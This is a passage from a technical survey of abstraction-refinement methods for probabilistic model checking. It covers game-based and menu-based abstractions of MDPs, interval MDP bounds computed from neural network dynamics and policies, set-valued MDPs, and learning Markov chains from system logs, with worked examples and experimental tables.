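In *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) use the gap between a lower and an upper bound to decide where to refine the partition. Their loop solves the game for both bounds, stops if they are close enough, and otherwise refines the partition. A user who only wants to check a threshold p could stop earlier, as soon as both bounds on the maximum lie on the same side of p.

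The loop always finds a block to split when the bounds differ. For both bounds on the minimum, the action player minimizes, so only the state player's goal differs. If the state player chose the same states for both bounds, the action player would face the same problem and the values would be equal. Different bounds therefore require the state player to choose different states in at least one block, which the loop can split.

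Strategy-based refinement compares an optimal strategy for the lower bound with one for the upper bound and finds the blocks where their choices differ. It splits each of these blocks into the states chosen for the lower bound, the states chosen for the upper bound, and the remaining states. On the four blocks of the running example, the state player chooses s2 for the lower bound on the minimum and s1 for the upper bound. Splitting {s1, s2} gives the exact value of 0.35.

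Value-based refinement considers all optimal choices instead of one per bound. It groups states by whether they attain only the lower bound, only the upper bound, both or neither. For example, when the checker computes the maximum for the block {s0, s1, s2}, only s0 attains the lower bound of 0, but all three states attain the upper bound of 1. s0 attains the upper bound because the state player can choose another state in the next round. Value-based refinement therefore separates s0 from {s1, s2}, which is enough to determine the maximum exactly. Strategy-based refinement uses a single optimal choice, such as s1, and produces {s0}, {s1} and {s2}, one block more than necessary.

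Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that a finer partition never loosens the bounds. The loop terminates on finite models. It also terminates on an infinite model if the initial partition keeps identically behaving states together and merging all such states would leave finitely many.

### Block counts and running times

Kattenbelt and colleagues started each experiment with three blocks, one each for the initial states, the target states and all other states. They refined until the bounds for the initial states differed by less than 0.01% in relative terms. The table shows the largest version of each model.

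| Model | Concrete states | Strategy-based: blocks, time | Value-based: blocks, time | PRISM on the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, 8 devices, 128 addresses | 2,092,513 | 1,720 in 4,293 s | 855 in 3,300 s | 270 s |
| Wireless LAN, back-off limit 5 | 1,295,218 | 5,569 in 4,512 s | 3,605 in 4,625 s | 90 s |
| CSMA/CD (Ethernet), back-off limit 7 | 2,221,189 | 3,297 in 3,687 s | 3,176 in 3,580 s | 134 s |
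| FireWire, delay 240 ns | 84,152 | 7,956 in 833 s | 5,572 in 7,681 s | 25 s |
| Randomized consensus, 5 processes, K = 16 | 1,257,216 | 9,987 in 39,803 s | 4,144 in 34,133 s | 14,956 s |

The abstractions are small for such precise bounds. The largest reduction in the paper's results is a factor of about 2,400, for the Zeroconf model in the table, although its text gives a figure of up to four orders of magnitude. Value-based refinement also produced a slightly smaller Zeroconf partition than the hand-made one, with 676 blocks instead of 737 for 4 devices and 64 addresses.

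For every model in the table, PRISM solved the full model faster than the loop found an abstraction with either method. The prototype first builds the full model and then groups its states, and on the Zeroconf model this construction took 3,287 of the 3,300 seconds. The experiments show that the loop can find small, precise game abstractions for these protocols, but not that it can handle a model too large for PRISM. That would require building the game directly from a program.

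Value-based refinement usually gave fewer blocks in fewer rounds. The main exception was FireWire, where it took 2,379 rounds and strategy-based refinement took 203. Solving the game, not building it, took most of the time there. To speed this up, the prototype starts value iteration from the lower bounds of the previous round, which remain valid after a split.

Value iteration from below climbs towards the correct value, so stopping early gives an "upper bound" that is too low. The prototype stops when the values change by less than one part in a million between iterations, which doesn't limit how far they still are from the correct ones. A "safe" verdict close to the threshold would need a stricter stopping rule.

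### Games built from C programs

*Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Software* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) builds the game from source code without constructing the full model. It extends C with functions that return random values and functions that return arbitrary ones. The action player controls the arbitrary values, such as user input. As in PASS, predicates define the blocks. A SAT solver, which decides whether a Boolean formula has a solution, computes the abstract transitions of each statement separately.

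Their example program first sets a counter c to 0, 1 or 2, and the action player decides which. It then sends messages, lowering c by 1 after each, until c reaches 0 or a message fails. Each message fails with probability 0.1. The highest probability of a failure is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, when c starts at 2.

The first abstraction records only whether a message has failed and whether c is 0. After the program lowers a positive c, the state player chooses whether c is now 0. A minimizing state player chooses 0 after the first message, which gives a lower bound of 0.1. A maximizing state player keeps c positive until a message eventually fails, which gives an upper bound of 1.

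The two strategies differ at the statement that lowers c. To separate the states behind the two choices, the tool computes the weakest precondition of "c is 0" for this statement. This gives the predicate "c is 1", and the bounds become [0.19, 1]. Another refinement at the same statement separates c = 2 from higher values, and both bounds become 0.19. The tool obtains each predicate from a single statement, whereas PASS needs an impossible path and an interpolant.

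The main tests used two network clients of about 1,000 lines each, with arrays and pointers. One was for ping, which checks whether another computer responds, and the other was for TFTP, a file transfer protocol. For each property, the table shows the fastest of several configurations.

| Program | Quantity | Predicates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | maximum probability of no reply to a request | 33 | 15.5 s |
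| Ping | maximum probability of connecting after two requests with packet loss | 45 | 87.2 s |
| Ping | maximum expected number of requests before connecting | 16 | 5.4 s |
| TFTP | maximum probability of establishing a write request | 39 | 57.8 s |
| TFTP | maximum probability of transferring some data | 51 | 96.5 s |
| TFTP | maximum expected amount of data sent before a timeout | 35 | 64.4 s |

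Kattenbelt and colleagues describe both utilities as significantly beyond PRISM's scope. They also compared their tool with PASS on one property of the retransmission protocol. Their tool took less than a second and used 6 predicates, while PASS took about 5 seconds and used 25 predicates on a comparable machine. The two tools read different input languages, however.

Whether the tool finishes can depend on which abstract state it refines. For the second ping property, the tool did not finish within an hour when it always refined the state with the widest gap, because it kept choosing abstract states that the program can never reach. It finished in 87 seconds when it refined the candidate closest to the start of the program.

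The ping and TFTP results apply to each program combined with Kattenbelt and colleagues' replacements for operating-system and network functions, including the failure probabilities they assumed. The tool supports neither floating-point arithmetic nor dynamic memory allocation, so it could analyse integer control code around a neural network but not an ordinary implementation of the network itself.

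### Menu-based abstraction

Wachter and Zhang's menu-based abstraction, which Dehnert and colleagues explain in their survey, reverses the order of the players' moves. The action player first picks an action from the block's "menu", the set of actions available in at least one of the block's states. The state player then picks a concrete state, and the run continues with that state's distribution for the chosen action.

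The state player may name a state where the chosen action is unavailable. In that case the game moves to an extra state, ⊥, and ends. The survey's rule is that ⊥ counts as a target when the game bounds the minimum, and doesn't count as one when it bounds the maximum. An unavailable action therefore has the value 1 for the minimum and 0 for the maximum, which is the worst outcome for the action player in both cases. The lower bound on the maximum satisfies

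$$x_B = \max_{a}\; \min_{s \in B}\; v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \begin{cases} \sum_{B'} P(s,a,B')\,x_{B'} & \text{if } a \text{ is available in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the upper bound on the minimum, the maximum and minimum trade places and the 0 becomes 1.

This rule makes the menu game much less precise on the four blocks of the running example. The menu of {s1, s2} contains a and b, but a is unavailable in s2 and b is unavailable in s1. When the game bounds the maximum, a minimizing state player can respond to either action by choosing the state where it is unavailable. The lower bound is then 0, so the maximum is only known to lie in [0, 1]. When the game bounds the minimum, a maximizing state player responds in the same way and raises the upper bound to 1. The lower bound on the minimum is 0.2, because both players then minimize and choose b and s2.

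| Blocks | Abstraction | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {s0}, {s1, s2}, {t}, {F} | state first (game) | [0.2, 0.5] | [1, 1] |
| {s0}, {s1, s2}, {t}, {F} | action first (menu) | [0.2, 1] | [0, 1] |
| {s0, s1, s2}, {t}, {F} | state first (game) | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
| {s0, s1, s2}, {t}, {F} | action first (menu) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

A different rule for ⊥ would make the bounds wrong. If ⊥ didn't count as a target for the minimum, the action player could pick b in {s1, s2}, and the state player could do no better than s2. The upper bound on the minimum would then be 0.2, but the true minimum is 0.35. Counting ⊥ as a target for the maximum would cause a false alarm in the reduced example, because the action player could pick a, which would guarantee at least 0.5, although the true probability is 0.35.

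The menu game loses precision in this example only because the two actions have different names. States s1 and s2 have one action each, so a modeller could give both actions the same name without changing the model's behaviour. The menu of {s1, s2} would then have one entry, available in both states, and the menu game would give the same bounds as the state-first game. The state-first game doesn't depend on action names, because it is built only from the distributions available in each state.

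### Precision against construction cost

Even if every action is available everywhere, choosing the action first can widen the bounds. Suppose a block contains positions on both sides of an obstacle. From the left side, a robot hits the obstacle with probability 0.9 if it steers right and 0.1 if it steers left, and from the right side these probabilities are reversed. A scheduler that sees the exact position can achieve 0.9 or 0.1 from either side. If the state player moves first, the game gives both values exactly. In the menu game, the action is chosen first and the state player then picks whichever side suits its goal, so the game only bounds the minimum and the maximum to [0.1, 0.9].

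The menu game can be much smaller than the state-first game. In the state-first game, each of the state player's options combines one distribution for every action available in a state. With ten actions and three possible lifted distributions for each, a single block may have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The menu game needs at most 30 distributions, because it treats each action separately. This also lets a tool that builds the abstraction from a program analyse the commands one at a time.

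Refinement can compensate for the menu game's lower precision. According to Dehnert and colleagues, every finite partition has a finer finite partition on which the menu game is at least as precise as the state-first game on the original. In the running example, separating s1 from s2 is enough. Which abstraction takes less computation overall depends on how many extra blocks the menu game needs. Kattenbelt and colleagues report that Wachter and Zhang added game-based abstraction to PASS and found that it was faster and produced smaller abstractions than the earlier path-based method.

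The action player in the menu game chooses without knowing the concrete state, so a controller that observes only the current block can follow the same strategy, and the bound that the strategy guarantees still holds. A strategy from the state-first game may require the controller to distinguish states within a block.

Katoen and Sher, in *Modal Stochastic Games*, shrink the state-first game in another way, by merging several of the state player's options into one. A move of the action player is "required" if all the merged options include it and "possible" if at least one does. The lower bound on the maximum uses only required moves, and the upper bound uses all possible ones. In their example, the state-first game gives the state player 8 options and places the maximum in [0.75, 1], while the modal game gives 5 options and places it in [0.5, 1]. Merging s1 and s2 this way in the running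 example leaves no required moves, and the bounds are the same as in the menu game. An inner refinement loop splits merged options until the bounds stop changing, and an outer loop splits blocks if the bounds are still too wide.

MeGARA, by Braitling and colleagues (2014), extends menu-based abstraction and its refinement to Markov automata, which also have random delays between steps.

### What a learned model must supply

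To build either game, a checker needs finitely many blocks and actions, and for every block a finite list of the lifted distributions its states can have. For the state-first game, it must also know which of these distributions occur in the same state. It can get all of this from a learned model with a finite table of transition probabilities. A "safe" or "unsafe" verdict then holds for the learned model without a further test, but may not hold for the real system.

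When a network returns a Gaussian, the state player can have infinitely many options. In the earlier example of a cell containing the numbers from 0 to 1, the probability of entering the bad region takes every value between 0.0013 and 0.16. Dehnert and colleagues mention the same difficulty for programs whose probabilities depend on the values of variables. They point to an extension, constraint Markov games, that describes a set of distributions by constraints instead of listing its members.

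For a neural network, the simplest constraints are the intervals of an interval MDP. An interval MDP follows the order of the menu game, with the scheduler picking an action before nature picks the probabilities. Most networks accept every action in every state, so the rule for unavailable actions rarely matters. But the obstacle example still loses precision, because intervals computed separately for each action don't record that the riskier action differs between the two sides of the cell. Keeping the precision of the state-first game would require constraints that link the distributions of all actions from the same state.

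A pure sampler provides neither a list nor bounds, and the state player may name states in the cell that the checker never sampled.

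## Interval abstractions computed from a neural network's weights

If a checker can read a neural network's weights and knows the distribution of the noise, it can calculate the probability bounds of an interval MDP without drawing any samples. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, did this for models of the form

$$x_{k+1} = f_a(x_k) + v_k,$$

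where the state $x_k$ is a vector of $n$ real numbers, $f_a$ is a trained network for action $a$, and $v_k$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The network predicts the mean of the next state, and the noise has the same covariance matrix everywhere. The number of actions is finite. In a driving model, each action can stand for a different steering controller.

### From a range of means to a range of risks

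Suppose the state is a single number, values above 1 are unsafe, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. Over some cell, the network's predicted mean ranges from 0 to 0.5. From a state with predicted mean $m$, the probability of an unsafe next state is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-m}{0.25}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. This risk rises with $m$. At $m = 0$ the unsafe region starts four standard deviations away, which gives about 0.00003, and at $m = 0.5$ it starts two standard deviations away, which gives about 0.023. The transition from this cell to the unsafe region therefore gets the interval [0.00003, 0.023].

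For a one-step threshold of p = 0.01, the interval decides nothing. If splitting the cell also splits the range of means in half, the checker can clear one half, and further splits settle most of the rest:

| Range of means | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict for p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 0.00003 | 0.023 | undecided |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.00003 | 0.0013 | safe |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.0013 | 0.023 | undecided |
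| [0.25, 0.375] | 0.0013 | 0.0062 | safe |
| [0.375, 0.5] | 0.0062 | 0.023 | undecided |
| [0.375, 0.4375] | 0.0062 | 0.012 | undecided |
| [0.4375, 0.5] | 0.012 | 0.023 | violated |

The risk equals 0.01 at a mean of about 0.418. The piece containing that mean stays undecided no matter how many times the checker splits it, but each split makes it smaller.

Wide intervals lead to a larger gap between the bounds over longer horizons. If every safe cell had the interval [0.00003, 0.023] for the probability of entering an unsafe state in one step, the probability of doing so within ten steps would be between about 0.0003 and 0.21.

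### The three-way verdict

For a fixed scheduler, an IMDP gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state. The verdict for a threshold p is:

- safe, if the upper bound is at most p;
- violated, if a valid lower bound exceeds p;
- undecided, otherwise.

A lower bound is valid if every concrete state in the starting cell reaches a bad state with at least that probability. A number that looks like a lower bound can fail this condition, as a case later in this section shows.

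If the property must hold under every scheduler, a "safe" verdict requires an upper bound of at most p for all schedulers, but a single scheduler with a valid lower bound above p proves a violation.

### Bounding the network over a cell

In the example, the range of means was given. Finding the exact range for a real network is intractable, so Adams and colleagues enclose it using linear relaxation, an existing technique from neural network verification. A ReLU neuron, for instance, outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. If the input $z$ ranges from −1 to 1 over the cell, the output lies between the lines $0$ and $(z+1)/2$. The method bounds each neuron with two such lines and combines them layer by layer to get two linear functions of the state that bound the network's output from below and above everywhere in the cell. It also works for sigmoid and tanh neurons.

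The relaxation also adds error. At $z = 0$ the neuron outputs 0, but the upper line gives 0.5. If such errors raised the top of the range of means from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, the upper bound on the risk would rise from 0.023 to 0.055. Smaller cells reduce this error too, because a neuron whose input never changes sign within a cell is exactly linear there.

With several dimensions, the calculation takes four steps:

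1. Change coordinates so that the noise is independent in each direction and has a standard deviation of 1. The cells are boxes in these coordinates, and the probability of landing in one is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities.
2. Evaluate the two linear functions at the $2^n$ corners of the starting cell. At each corner they define a box that contains the predicted mean.
3. Take the convex hull of these boxes, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Every mean predicted from the cell lies inside it.
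4. Find the points in the hull that give the lowest and the highest probability of landing in the target cell.

In the last step, finding the highest probability is a convex optimization problem, and the lowest always occurs at a corner of the hull. But the checker needs both probabilities for every action and every pair of cells, so Adams and colleagues usually enclose the hull in a box and treat each coordinate separately. The probability of landing in the target is highest when the mean is as close as possible to the target's centre and lowest when it is as far away as possible.

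If the target in the one-dimensional example is the interval from 0.25 to 0.5, its centre, 0.375, is a possible mean and gives the upper bound, 0.38. The possible mean farthest from the centre is 0, which gives the lower bound, 0.14. The checker only evaluates a formula at these two points, so it needs no optimization. The box makes the bounds looser, so in their experiments Adams and colleagues went back to the corners of the hull for lower bounds on targets that overlap the range of means.

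### Choosing actions and classifying cells

Adams and colleagues wanted to synthesize a controller as well as verify the model. Their requirements are formulas of a temporal logic for finite runs, such as "never enter the obstacle and eventually reach the destination". A run also fails if it leaves the region of interest. The solver picks the scheduler that maximizes the lowest probability of success the intervals allow. A second calculation keeps this scheduler fixed and finds the highest probability they allow. The paper's theorem states that if the network model runs under this scheduler from any state in the starting cell, its probability of success lies between these two values. The scheduler's choices depend only on which cells the run has visited, so a controller can follow it directly.

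A cell is then labeled "yes" if the lower bound on its probability of success is at least 0.95, "no" if the upper bound is below 0.95, and undecided otherwise. The 0.95 threshold corresponds to p = 0.05 for failure.

A "no" applies only to the computed scheduler. That scheduler depends on the bounds, so a coarse abstraction may lead to a poor choice of actions. In the car experiment, some cells changed from "no" to "yes" during refinement as tighter bounds led the solver to a better scheduler.

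### Counterexamples in an interval model

When the upper bound exceeds p, the counterexample consists of a scheduler and nature's choice of probabilities within the intervals. That choice may not match any concrete state. Suppose that in the one-dimensional example states below 0 are also dangerous, because they lead to an accident later:

| Next state | If the mean is 0 | If the mean is 0.5 | A choice the intervals allow |
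|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.477 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.954 | 0.500 |
| above 1 | 0.00003 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The middle two columns give the ends of each interval, so nature can give both dangerous outcomes a high probability at once, as in the last column. In the network, the probability of ending above 1 is 0.023 only when the mean is 0.5, and the probability of ending below 0 is 0.477 only when the mean is about 0.014. No state has both probabilities, and no mixture of states does either, because mixing in a lower mean would reduce the probability of ending above 1.

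Nature's choice can also match a real state that very few runs visit. The mean of 0.5 may occur only at one edge of the cell, yet nature can use it for every run that enters the cell.

A checker can deal with both problems by keeping the scheduler and calculating the lower bound, instead of testing the counterexample directly. If the bound exceeds p, the violation is real. Otherwise, the checker splits cells next.

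Neither Adams and colleagues nor Bacci and Parker, whose method comes later in this section, reduce their counterexamples to critical subsystems. One way to do so would be to fix both the scheduler and nature's choice, which turns the IMDP into an ordinary Markov chain. The path searches and mixed-integer programs described earlier then apply unchanged. The resulting subsystem would identify the cells behind the suspected violation, which are good candidates for splitting, but it would be spurious whenever nature's choice is spurious. A subsystem whose probability exceeds p using only the lower ends of the intervals would prove the violation, for the reason given in the section on simulation relations.

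Finding the smallest subsystem over all of nature's choices would be harder, because the transition probabilities would become unknowns. They multiply other unknowns in the mixed-integer program, so its constraints would no longer be linear.

### Which cells to split

After each round, Adams and colleagues calculate a score for every cell $q$:

$$\theta(q) = \bigl(\hat p(q) - \check p(q)\bigr)\sum_{a}\sum_{q'}\bigl(\hat P(q',a,q) - \check P(q',a,q)\bigr).$$

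Here $\check p(q)$ and $\hat p(q)$ are the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success from $q$, and $\check P(q',a,q)$ and $\hat P(q',a,q)$ are the bounds on the probability of moving from $q'$ to $q$. (The paper prints the first difference with its terms reversed, which would make the scores negative.) A cell gets a high score if its result is uncertain and many cells have an uncertain probability of moving into it. If its result is already clear, or runs cannot reach it, the score is low and the cell stays large.

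In each round, the method splits a fixed number of the highest-scoring cells, each along a single dimension. It measures how much the two linear functions stretch each edge of a cell and cuts across the edge they stretch most. The aim is to shrink the hull of possible means as much as possible.

Earlier refinement of interval models was less selective. *StocHy* (Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate, 2019) presents a tool that splits every cell whose error exceeds a chosen maximum, in all dimensions at once. Its case studies use models with known equations, not trained networks.

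Unlike CEGAR, the loop never extracts or tests a counterexample. It is closer to Kattenbelt and colleagues' refinement of games, which compares the states that two strategies pick. Here nature picks probabilities from intervals rather than states, so the loop can't make that comparison and has to base its score on the widths of the intervals.

### The 2022 experiments

Adams and colleagues trained networks on data from three nonlinear systems in the literature and ran the loop on a laptop:

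| System | Actions | Network for each action | Final cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional switched system | 4 | 3 layers of 20 neurons | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Car, with position and orientation | 7 | 4 layers of 50 neurons | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Five-dimensional system | 3 | 5 layers of 100 neurons | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

The car had to overtake an obstacle and reach a region beyond it. Refinement concentrated on critical areas, such as the corners around the obstacle, and left most of the space coarse. The refined abstraction had about one-fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution used. It is not entirely clear from the paper whether the figure of 10,000 refers to the refined abstraction or to that grid. In the five-dimensional case, calculating the intervals took an hour and a half of the two hours.

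The paper presents the probability bounds as coloured maps and gives no averages. For the five-dimensional system, it reports that the computed scheduler is guaranteed to succeed almost always or almost never from each point in a large part of the space. These guarantees apply to the networks, and the theorem does not account for differences between a network and the system that produced its training data.

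### A rerun on a larger model

Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025) compared these interval bounds with a new abstraction in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*. An IMDP stores one interval for every pair of cells, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of cells. If the noise is independent in each dimension, the probability of landing in a box is the product of the probabilities for each dimension, so the intervals can be stored separately by dimension. A grid with 10 divisions in each of four dimensions then needs 40 intervals for each cell and action instead of 10,000, not counting those for leaving the grid.

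Keeping the intervals for each dimension separate also excludes some impossible distributions. In an example by Mathiesen and colleagues with two divisions in each of two dimensions, multiplying the bounds gives intervals that allow the four probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.22. The first, 0.4, is the upper bound of its interval and can only occur if the first row has probability 0.5 and the first column has probability 0.8. The fourth cell, in the other row and column, must then have probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, not 0.22.

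One benchmark was a neural model of a cart balancing a pole, with four dimensions, two actions and a uniform grid of 192,000 cells. The requirement was to remain safe for ten steps.

| | Adams and colleagues' bounds | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build the abstraction | 42,326 s | 236 s |
| Time to solve it | 4 s | 551 s |
| Memory | 1,591 MB | 611 MB |
| Average lower bound on staying safe | 0.000 | 0.004 |
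| Average gap between the bounds | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The total time fell from almost 12 hours to 13 minutes, but the guaranteed probability of staying safe averaged below half a percent with both methods, so most cells would remain undecided for nearly any useful threshold. The average gap was slightly wider with the new method, although its lower bound was at least as good in every cell. This may be because the two methods chose different schedulers, which affect the gap.

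The comparison doesn't test adaptive refinement, because both methods used the same uniform grid. Mathiesen and colleagues' approach requires a grid, and they acknowledge that cells of different sizes can help. The approach did best on linear models. In six dimensions, where the older method ran out of memory, it guaranteed an average probability of 0.958.

The framework also covers networks that predict a variance as well as a mean. The printed formula for the upper bound needs a correction in this case, because it uses only the smallest and largest variance in the cell. Suppose the mean is 0, the target runs from 1 to 1.1, and the standard deviation can range from 0.5 to 2. The probability of landing in the target is 0.009 when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.023 when it is 1, and 0.017 when it is 2. A checker that used only the two extremes could therefore report an upper bound that is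 too low and declare an unsafe model safe. The cart model isn't affected, because its noise is the same in every state.

### When the policy supplies the randomness

A neural network policy can also choose its actions at random. Bacci and Parker (2022) verify such policies in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their environment, a known function determines the next state from the current state and action, so the policy is the only source of randomness. The policy and environment together form the concrete model, a Markov chain over real-valued states. The property to verify is an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

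The policy network outputs a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(s)(a_j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

To bound the probability of an action over a cell, Bacci and Parker first find the lowest and highest value of every score using mixed-integer linear programs. In these programs, a 0–1 variable for each ReLU neuron indicates whether it is active. The probability of an action is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. If there are two actions and both scores range from 0 to 1, the upper bound is $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, and the lower bound is about 0.27. The paper's formula uses one minus the lowest value for the other scores, which would give an upper bound of 0.5 here, and that is too low. These bounds can be loose, because the state with the highest score for one action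 may not have the lowest scores for the others.

For each action, another calculation encloses all the next states in a single new cell. The cells are polyhedra whose faces can point only in certain directions. Rectangles and octagons are special cases, and users can also choose directions that suit the policy.

Refinement splits a cell into pieces until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen limit within any piece. The programs are slow to solve, so the tool first evaluates the policy at 1,000 random points in the piece. If the probabilities at these points vary by more than the limit, it splits the piece without solving the programs. Otherwise, it solves them to check that the random points haven't missed a larger variation. It places each cut to best separate states where the policy is likely to take the action from states where it is not. The tool therefore chooses cuts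 based on the policy's behaviour, without considering the risk of failure.

The policies had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The table shows some of the results. "Merging" means the tool reuses an earlier cell if a new one lies entirely inside it, which keeps the abstraction small.

| Environment | Cells | Limit on variation | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
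| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | octagons | 0.5 | no | 0.12 | 52 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum, 6 steps | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

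The ball policy must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it with a paddle. Octagons prove that it never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 from rectangles is due entirely to the cells' shape. The cruise control policy must not overtake the car ahead, and the best upper bound on its probability of failing is 0.031. This proves it safe for p = 0.05, but the result would be undecided for p = 0.01, since an upper bound can't prove that the policy ever fails. The horizons are short because the tool typically couldn't check longer ones within three hours.

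A "safe" verdict here applies to the policy network combined with the environment's equations.

### A value that is not a lower bound

Bacci and Parker's IMDP has actions, although the concrete model is a Markov chain, which has none. Each action stands for one piece of the current cell, and the solver chooses among them. In the game from the previous section, the state player would make this choice.

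The solver can calculate two values for the probability of failure. For the first, the choice of piece and nature both maximize it, which gives a true upper bound. For the second, the choice of piece still maximizes it but nature minimizes it. Bacci and Parker note, without explaining why, that this max-min value isn't necessarily a lower bound. Their definitions suggest two reasons.

Maximizing over the pieces selects the most dangerous one, even if the run is in another. Suppose the probability of failure is between 0.1 and 0.2 in a cell's left piece and between 0.6 and 0.7 in its right piece. The max-min value is 0.6, but a run that starts in the left piece fails with probability at most 0.2. For p = 0.5, treating 0.6 as a lower bound would produce a false "violated" verdict for that run.

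The other reason is that a cell counts as failed if any of its states is a failure state. Suppose values above 1 are failures and the calculation encloses the next states in a cell from 0.9 to 1.1. In the IMDP, failure is then certain, although a run at 0.95 is safe.

A valid lower bound would need to minimize over the pieces as well as over nature's choices, and to count a cell as failed only if all its states are failures. In the example, minimizing over the pieces lowers the computed value from 0.6 to 0.1. Adams and colleagues avoid this problem because the actions in their model are real options of the controller. Maximizing over them therefore yields a scheduler that the network model can follow, with a probability of success at least as high as the calculated one.

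### What intervals lose

The impossible distributions in the earlier examples arise because each interval constrains only one target cell. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) illustrates this with a system whose uniform noise is divided into five regions with probability 0.2 each. From the starting cell, noise in region 1 leads to cell s1 or s2, noise in region 2 leads to s2 or s3, and so on up to region 5, which leads to s5 or s6.

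To calculate intervals, a checker adds up the probabilities of the regions that might lead to each cell. This gives an upper bound of 0.2 for s1 and s6 and 0.4 for each cell between them. All the lower bounds are 0, because no region is certain to lead to a particular cell. The intervals therefore allow probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for s1, s2 and s3, and 0 for the other cells. The system can't produce this distribution, because noise in region 5 always leads to s5 or s6.

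One remedy is to add intervals for groups of cells, such as a lower bound of 0.2 for s5 and s6 together. The solver must then use general linear programming, and the user has to decide which groups to include. Gracia and Lahijanian prefer a set-valued MDP, which keeps the noise regions. In each step, a random draw selects a region with its known probability, and nature then picks any cell to which that region can lead. For an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state, the equation becomes

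$$x_s = \max_a \sum_{c} P(c)\, \max_{s' \in q(s,a,c)} x_{s'},$$

where $c$ runs over the noise regions and $q(s,a,c)$ is the set of cells that the run can enter from $s$ under action $a$ with noise in $c$. The solver only has to search each set for its largest value.

If s2 and s3 are the bad cells, the intervals place the one-step risk between 0 and 0.8. In the set-valued model, nature can send only regions 1, 2 and 3 to a bad cell, so the upper bound is 0.6. Region 2 leads to a bad cell whatever nature picks, so the lower bound is 0.2. The set-valued model therefore proves safety for p = 0.7 and a violation for p = 0.1, while the intervals leave both cases undecided.

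Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise regions, the set-valued model's bounds are never looser than those of the intervals, with or without groups. In their experiments the gap between the lower and upper bounds, averaged over all cells, shrank considerably:

| System | Cells | Gap with intervals | Gap with set-valued model | Solving time, intervals | Solving time, set-valued |
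|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 min | 4.5 min |
| Vehicle, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 min | 24.4 min |
| Temperature of 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 min | 6.8 min |

None of these systems is a neural network, and the proof doesn't cover intervals like those of Adams and colleagues, who calculate Gaussian probabilities directly instead of adding up noise regions. In the Gaussian example at the start of this section, noise above 0.5 can carry a run past 1. If one noise region spans 0.45 to 0.55, all of it must count as dangerous in the set-valued model, which raises the upper bound from 0.023 to 0.036. Whether the set-valued model is tighter for a given network would depend on how finely the user divides the noise.

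The set-valued model needs only an enclosure of the next states for each combination of cell, action and noise region. It doesn't require Gaussian noise or a formula for the transition probabilities. In principle, a checker with access to the weights could therefore apply it to a sampler $s' = f(s, a, \varepsilon)$ by relaxing the network over the state and the noise together. The obstacle is the number of noise regions, which already reaches ten billion with ten noise variables and ten divisions of each. A diffusion model typically draws far more than ten noise variables for a single step.

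## Learning, abstraction and refinement from system logs

The refinement loops described so far start from a program, a table of probabilities or a network's weights. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) presents LAR, a refinement loop that needs only recorded runs of a system and a way to record more. LAR could therefore also work on a neural sampler whose weights are inaccessible.

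The model that LAR learns is a Markov chain, not a neural network. The chain is the abstraction, and the concrete model is the system that produces the recordings. One round has seven steps:

1. Use the current predicates to turn each recorded trace, a series of snapshots of the system's variables, into a sequence of blocks.
2. Learn a Markov chain from these sequences by merging similar histories.
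3. Check the threshold property on the chain. If it holds, report "verified" and return the chain as evidence.
4. If it fails, extract a smallest set of paths whose total probability exceeds p.
5. Record new traces and test whether the system follows these paths with probability above p. If it does, report a violation.
6. Otherwise, find the transition whose probability in the chain most exceeds its frequency in the traces.
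7. Train a classifier to split the block where this transition starts, add the classifier's boundary as a new predicate, and start again.

### Learning a chain from traces

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with the Crowds protocol, where observe0 counts how many times dishonest members observe the true sender. As before, a count above 1 is the bad outcome, and the threshold is 0.2. The log contains 32 variables, but the first abstraction uses only the predicate from the property, "observe0 > 1". A trace in which observe0 takes the values 0, 1, 2, 2 becomes 0011, where 1 stands for the bad block.

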